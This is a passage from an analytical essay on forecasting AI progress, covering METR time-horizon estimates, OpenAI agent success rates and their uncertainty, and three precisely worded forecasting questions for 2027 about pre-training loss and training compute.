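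At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 20 months of progress, so the gap alone would delay forecasts based on benchmarks without refuting them. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing. He finds that the task length at the 80% level at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports these estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

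| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In March the agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Success in October fell by 11 points when task length doubled. If that pattern continues to longer tasks, the agents would succeed on about 24% of eight-to-sixteen-hour tasks, and the task length at a 23% success rate would have roughly quadrupled since March, doubling every three and a half months. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows that Naam's conclusion depends on the 80% standard.

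That standard makes sense for work that nobody checks. A lower success rate can still save time when a researcher can quickly spot a failure. Success also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. If researchers start giving agents harder work, the average success rate could stay flat while the agents improve.

METR is also cautious about its measurements. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to set an upper limit. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In June, METR (2026) said that none of its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust.

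Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests in November. The new version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

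A forecaster should therefore say which skills a plateau forecast covers. Base models might keep improving at code while their judgement improves much more slowly, and a single index would hide the difference.

### Three questions for 2027

Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Epoch AI may already have similar questions. Forecasters should use those questions if the criteria are equally specific, because past forecasts provide a baseline.

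**Will OpenAI report a pre-training loss of 0.70 or lower by 31 December 2027?** The loss must be measured on the same snapshot of OpenAI's code as the November 2026 figures, with the same tokenizer or a conversion that OpenAI publishes. The question resolves "yes" if OpenAI reports such a loss for any of its base models by the deadline. It resolves "no" if OpenAI doesn't, but publishes at least one new loss in the last three months of 2027. The question is void if OpenAI publishes no new loss in those months, or if it says before reaching 0.70 that it has stopped at an agreed safety limit. If the loss kept falling at its average rate since GPT-4, it would be about 0.715 at the deadline. At the 2026 rate, it would be about 0.59.

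**Did GPT-6 use more training compute than GPT-4.5?** This question will be resolved using OpenAI's own figures if it publishes them for both models by 31 December 2027, and otherwise using Epoch AI's central estimates on that date. The total includes pre-training and post-training of the first model OpenAI released as GPT-6, but not experiments or the compute used to generate synthetic data. The question is void if either model has no estimate. Relying on Epoch AI might mean that it judges its own forecast, but few other organisations publish such estimates.

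**Will a lab release a model before 1 January 2028 whose pre-training took at least 10^27 operations?** The question resolves "yes" if the developer publishes a figure that high, or Epoch AI publishes a central estimate that high, by 31 March 2028. Otherwise it resolves "no". RL compute doesn't count, because otherwise a lab could pass the threshold without a larger pre-training run. A "yes" would show that at least one lab had enough chips and thought such a run worth the cost. A forecaster could learn less from a "no", because Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models that took less than a tenth as much compute.
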